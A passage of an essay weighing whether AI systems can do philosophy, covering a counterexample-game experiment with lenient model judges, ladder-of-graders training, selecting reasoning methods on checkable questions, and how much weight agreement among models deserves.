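Some early counterexamples were good. Opus challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun with the example of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Others were bad. One used a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away to challenge a definition that said neighbours live in "close proximity". Two miles may well count as close in the countryside, so the definition already covers the case.

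To check Opus's judgments, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 of its counterexamples without knowing which round they came from. They accepted 32% on average, whereas Opus accepted 60%. The human raters often disagreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.10 and 0.38 for each pair, and Opus's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.42. So Opus could tell to some extent which counterexamples were better, but it was much too lenient.

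In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual human rater, Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. A human rater agreed with Opus's rejections 90% of the time, but with its acceptances only 47% of the time. One counterexample, about children's make-believe, which has no fixed rules, persuaded Opus and one human that a game needn't have rules. Opus appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, while the other four humans simply denied that make-believe without rules is a game.

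In the 50-round trials, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. The models probably kept producing bad counterexamples, and each revision then complicated the definition to fix a fault it didn't have. Better definitions would also make valid counterexamples rarer, but that can't explain the whole fall if accuracy had stopped improving. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made little difference.

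Humans did not rate the accuracy of the definitions, so the finding that accuracy stopped improving depends on Opus's ratings. A judge that accepts too many counterexamples might also fail to recognise a good definition. Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play the game either. Philosophers have improved their accounts of some concepts, such as causation, but over much longer periods. People might also get stuck if they had to find a new counterexample every few minutes.

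### Why AI might do better than people

The evidence so far concerns models that are worse at this than experts. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, considers how good future systems could become. The writer, who uses a pen name, puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. They think it likely that such systems would at least get closer to the right answers than people do, and give three main reasons:

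- **Philosophy needs few experiments.** A system can work on most philosophical problems just by thinking, so progress could be fast.
- **People manage it.** We know things that nobody can check, for example that the universe did not spring into existence five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, not for philosophical insight, yet they developed a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. Developers can aim at philosophical ability directly.
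- **Advanced AI could find better methods.** Even if nobody can now describe a reliable way to train a philosopher, a large number of very capable systems might discover one.

The second reason is the most interesting, but its uncontroversial examples don't establish much. Nearly everybody agrees that the universe is more than five minutes old, so a model could learn this from almost any text. People disagree about whether we also know the answers to contested questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we know some, and that philosophers have at least learned to reject certain theories, such as the view that we should maximise average well-being.

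Bentham's Bulldog argues that a system without feelings could still see what is bad about pain, because models will probably pick up human intuitions from human text, and current models already agree that pointless pain is bad. But a model that gets its intuitions this way may also pick up mistaken ones. For example, it may learn that causing harm is worse than allowing it, whether or not that is true.

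Careful reasoning would not necessarily correct a mistake of this kind. Somebody who believes that foreigners' suffering doesn't matter can apply that belief consistently to trade, war and immigration. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent and leave wrong starting points in place, but hopes that superintelligent systems would start from better intuitions, because they presumably wouldn't have familiar biases such as ignoring the size of a problem. That is plausible for biases that cause errors on checkable questions, since training can penalise those errors. There is less reason to expect improvement where an intuition affects only moral judgements.

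### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog describes a training method in which human philosophers first grade a model's philosophical skill, and developers train the model to get better grades. That model then grades the next one, and so on. The graders assess how well a model reasons and don't reward it for agreeing with them. The method depends on the assumption that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. For example, many people can tell that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, was very good at philosophy, though few could have written his books.

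There is some evidence that the first step works. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B. Before training, on one part of the dataset, Qwen gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the worst critiques by models, which the expert had scored 0.1 or less. It made this mistake with only 10% of equally bad critiques by people. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of these critiques such a high score. The training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8 on critiques Qwen had not seen, and most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques.

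Qwen may have rated other models' writing higher for its fluent, confident style. But some of the model-written critiques were included in the dataset because earlier model judges had overrated them, and this selection may account for part of the difference.

The later steps of the ladder are more doubtful, because a grader will pass an error that it would make itself. Suppose a model produces 100 arguments, of which 60 are sound, 30 have a flaw that the grader usually notices, and 10 have a flaw that it shares. If the grader catches 90% of the noticeable flaws and none of the shared ones, 73 arguments pass:

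| | Sound | Noticeable flaw | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grading | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After one round | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| After two rounds | 60 | 0.3 | 10 |

The grading is worth doing because it removes most of the errors, but it raises the share of arguments with the shared flaw from 10% to about 14% of those that remain. If developers train the next model on these arguments, it will learn the flaw and will be unlikely to mark it down when it grades arguments. Since the first graders are people, the shared flaws could include human biases that nobody has recognised.

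The Counterexample Game shows how this might happen. Opus judged cases that Opus had invented, and it accepted nearly twice as many as people did. Using a second model as a check may not help much. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two model judges scored other models' defences of their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time and found that most of the models rarely failed outright. Human reviewers settled the 352 disagreements, but these would not include errors that both judges missed. Two judges who pass nearly everything will also agree most of the time, even if their judgement is poor.

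Model graders can be unreliable even on a narrower task. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) used one to decide whether models had recovered the premises and conclusions of published arguments. The researchers compared candidate graders with a human's labels, and the one they chose had a kappa of only about 0.52 with the human.

These problems don't rule out the ladder. A more capable grader might find a flaw shared by the graders that trained it, just as students sometimes find mistakes in their professors' work. But the new model would need some source of insight besides its grades, and it may get a low grade for raising a correct but unfamiliar objection. Bentham's Bulldog also recognises that skill may not lead to agreement, since the best possible Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the best possible utilitarian.

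### Choosing methods on questions with answers

Bentham's Bulldog describes another plan, arguably the most promising, from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions and another on simple theories, and they might differ in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles. Developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best.

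This avoids the main problem with the ladder because the grades depend on facts about the world, not on another reasoner's judgment. For instance, a way of reasoning that leads to the fallacy about Mary's ace should do badly on logic problems with known answers and be eliminated.

However, the tests can't distinguish two systems that differ only on questions whose answers can't be checked. Two systems could be equally good at physics and forecasting, while one treats the intuition that killing is worse than letting die as evidence about morality and the other dismisses it as a bias. No result in physics would favour either system.

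Tests in subjects like physics might favour the wrong method for ethics. Untrained intuitions about physics, such as the belief that heavier objects always fall faster, are often mistaken, and experiments can replace them. A contest in physics could therefore select systems that give intuitions little weight. In ethics, there may be little evidence besides intuitions, so the winning system might discard most of the evidence it needs. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning in checkable subjects may differ from good reasoning elsewhere, and that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

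Evidence on whether methods of reasoning carry over from one subject to another is mixed. Extended thinking, which developers train largely with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, made little difference to how well models judged critiques, but models that are better at other tasks tend to judge critiques better. Developers could test the plan on a small scale by selecting the ways of reasoning that work best in mathematics and physics, then measuring how well they work for political forecasts. Success would show that good methods carry over between very different subjects, but not that they carry over to ethics.

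### When models agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining several methods and trusting the answers that very different systems agree on. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the systems' errors are more independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of five models judges such claims correctly 70% of the time. If all five accept the claim and their errors are independent, the odds that it is true are (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. If they always make the same errors, the probability is 70%, the same as if one model had accepted it.

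Kim and colleagues found that when two models miss the same question, they often choose the same wrong answer, so current models are far from independent. Systems that follow different rules of reasoning might agree by accident less often, unless they all learned their intuitions from the same books and websites. Human philosophers also read many of the same books, so agreement among them has a similar weakness. Even an AI system that shared all our errors of intuition could be a better philosopher than we are if it made fewer errors of other kinds.

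Agreement among models would be stronger evidence if they had learned from different text. Researchers could, for example, remove every discussion of a moral theory from one model's training text and see whether the model arrived at the theory anyway. Agreement on a conclusion that most of the models' training text rejects would also be more informative, because copying would not easily explain it. But similar later training might still explain it, as it may explain why several companies' models tend to answer "no".
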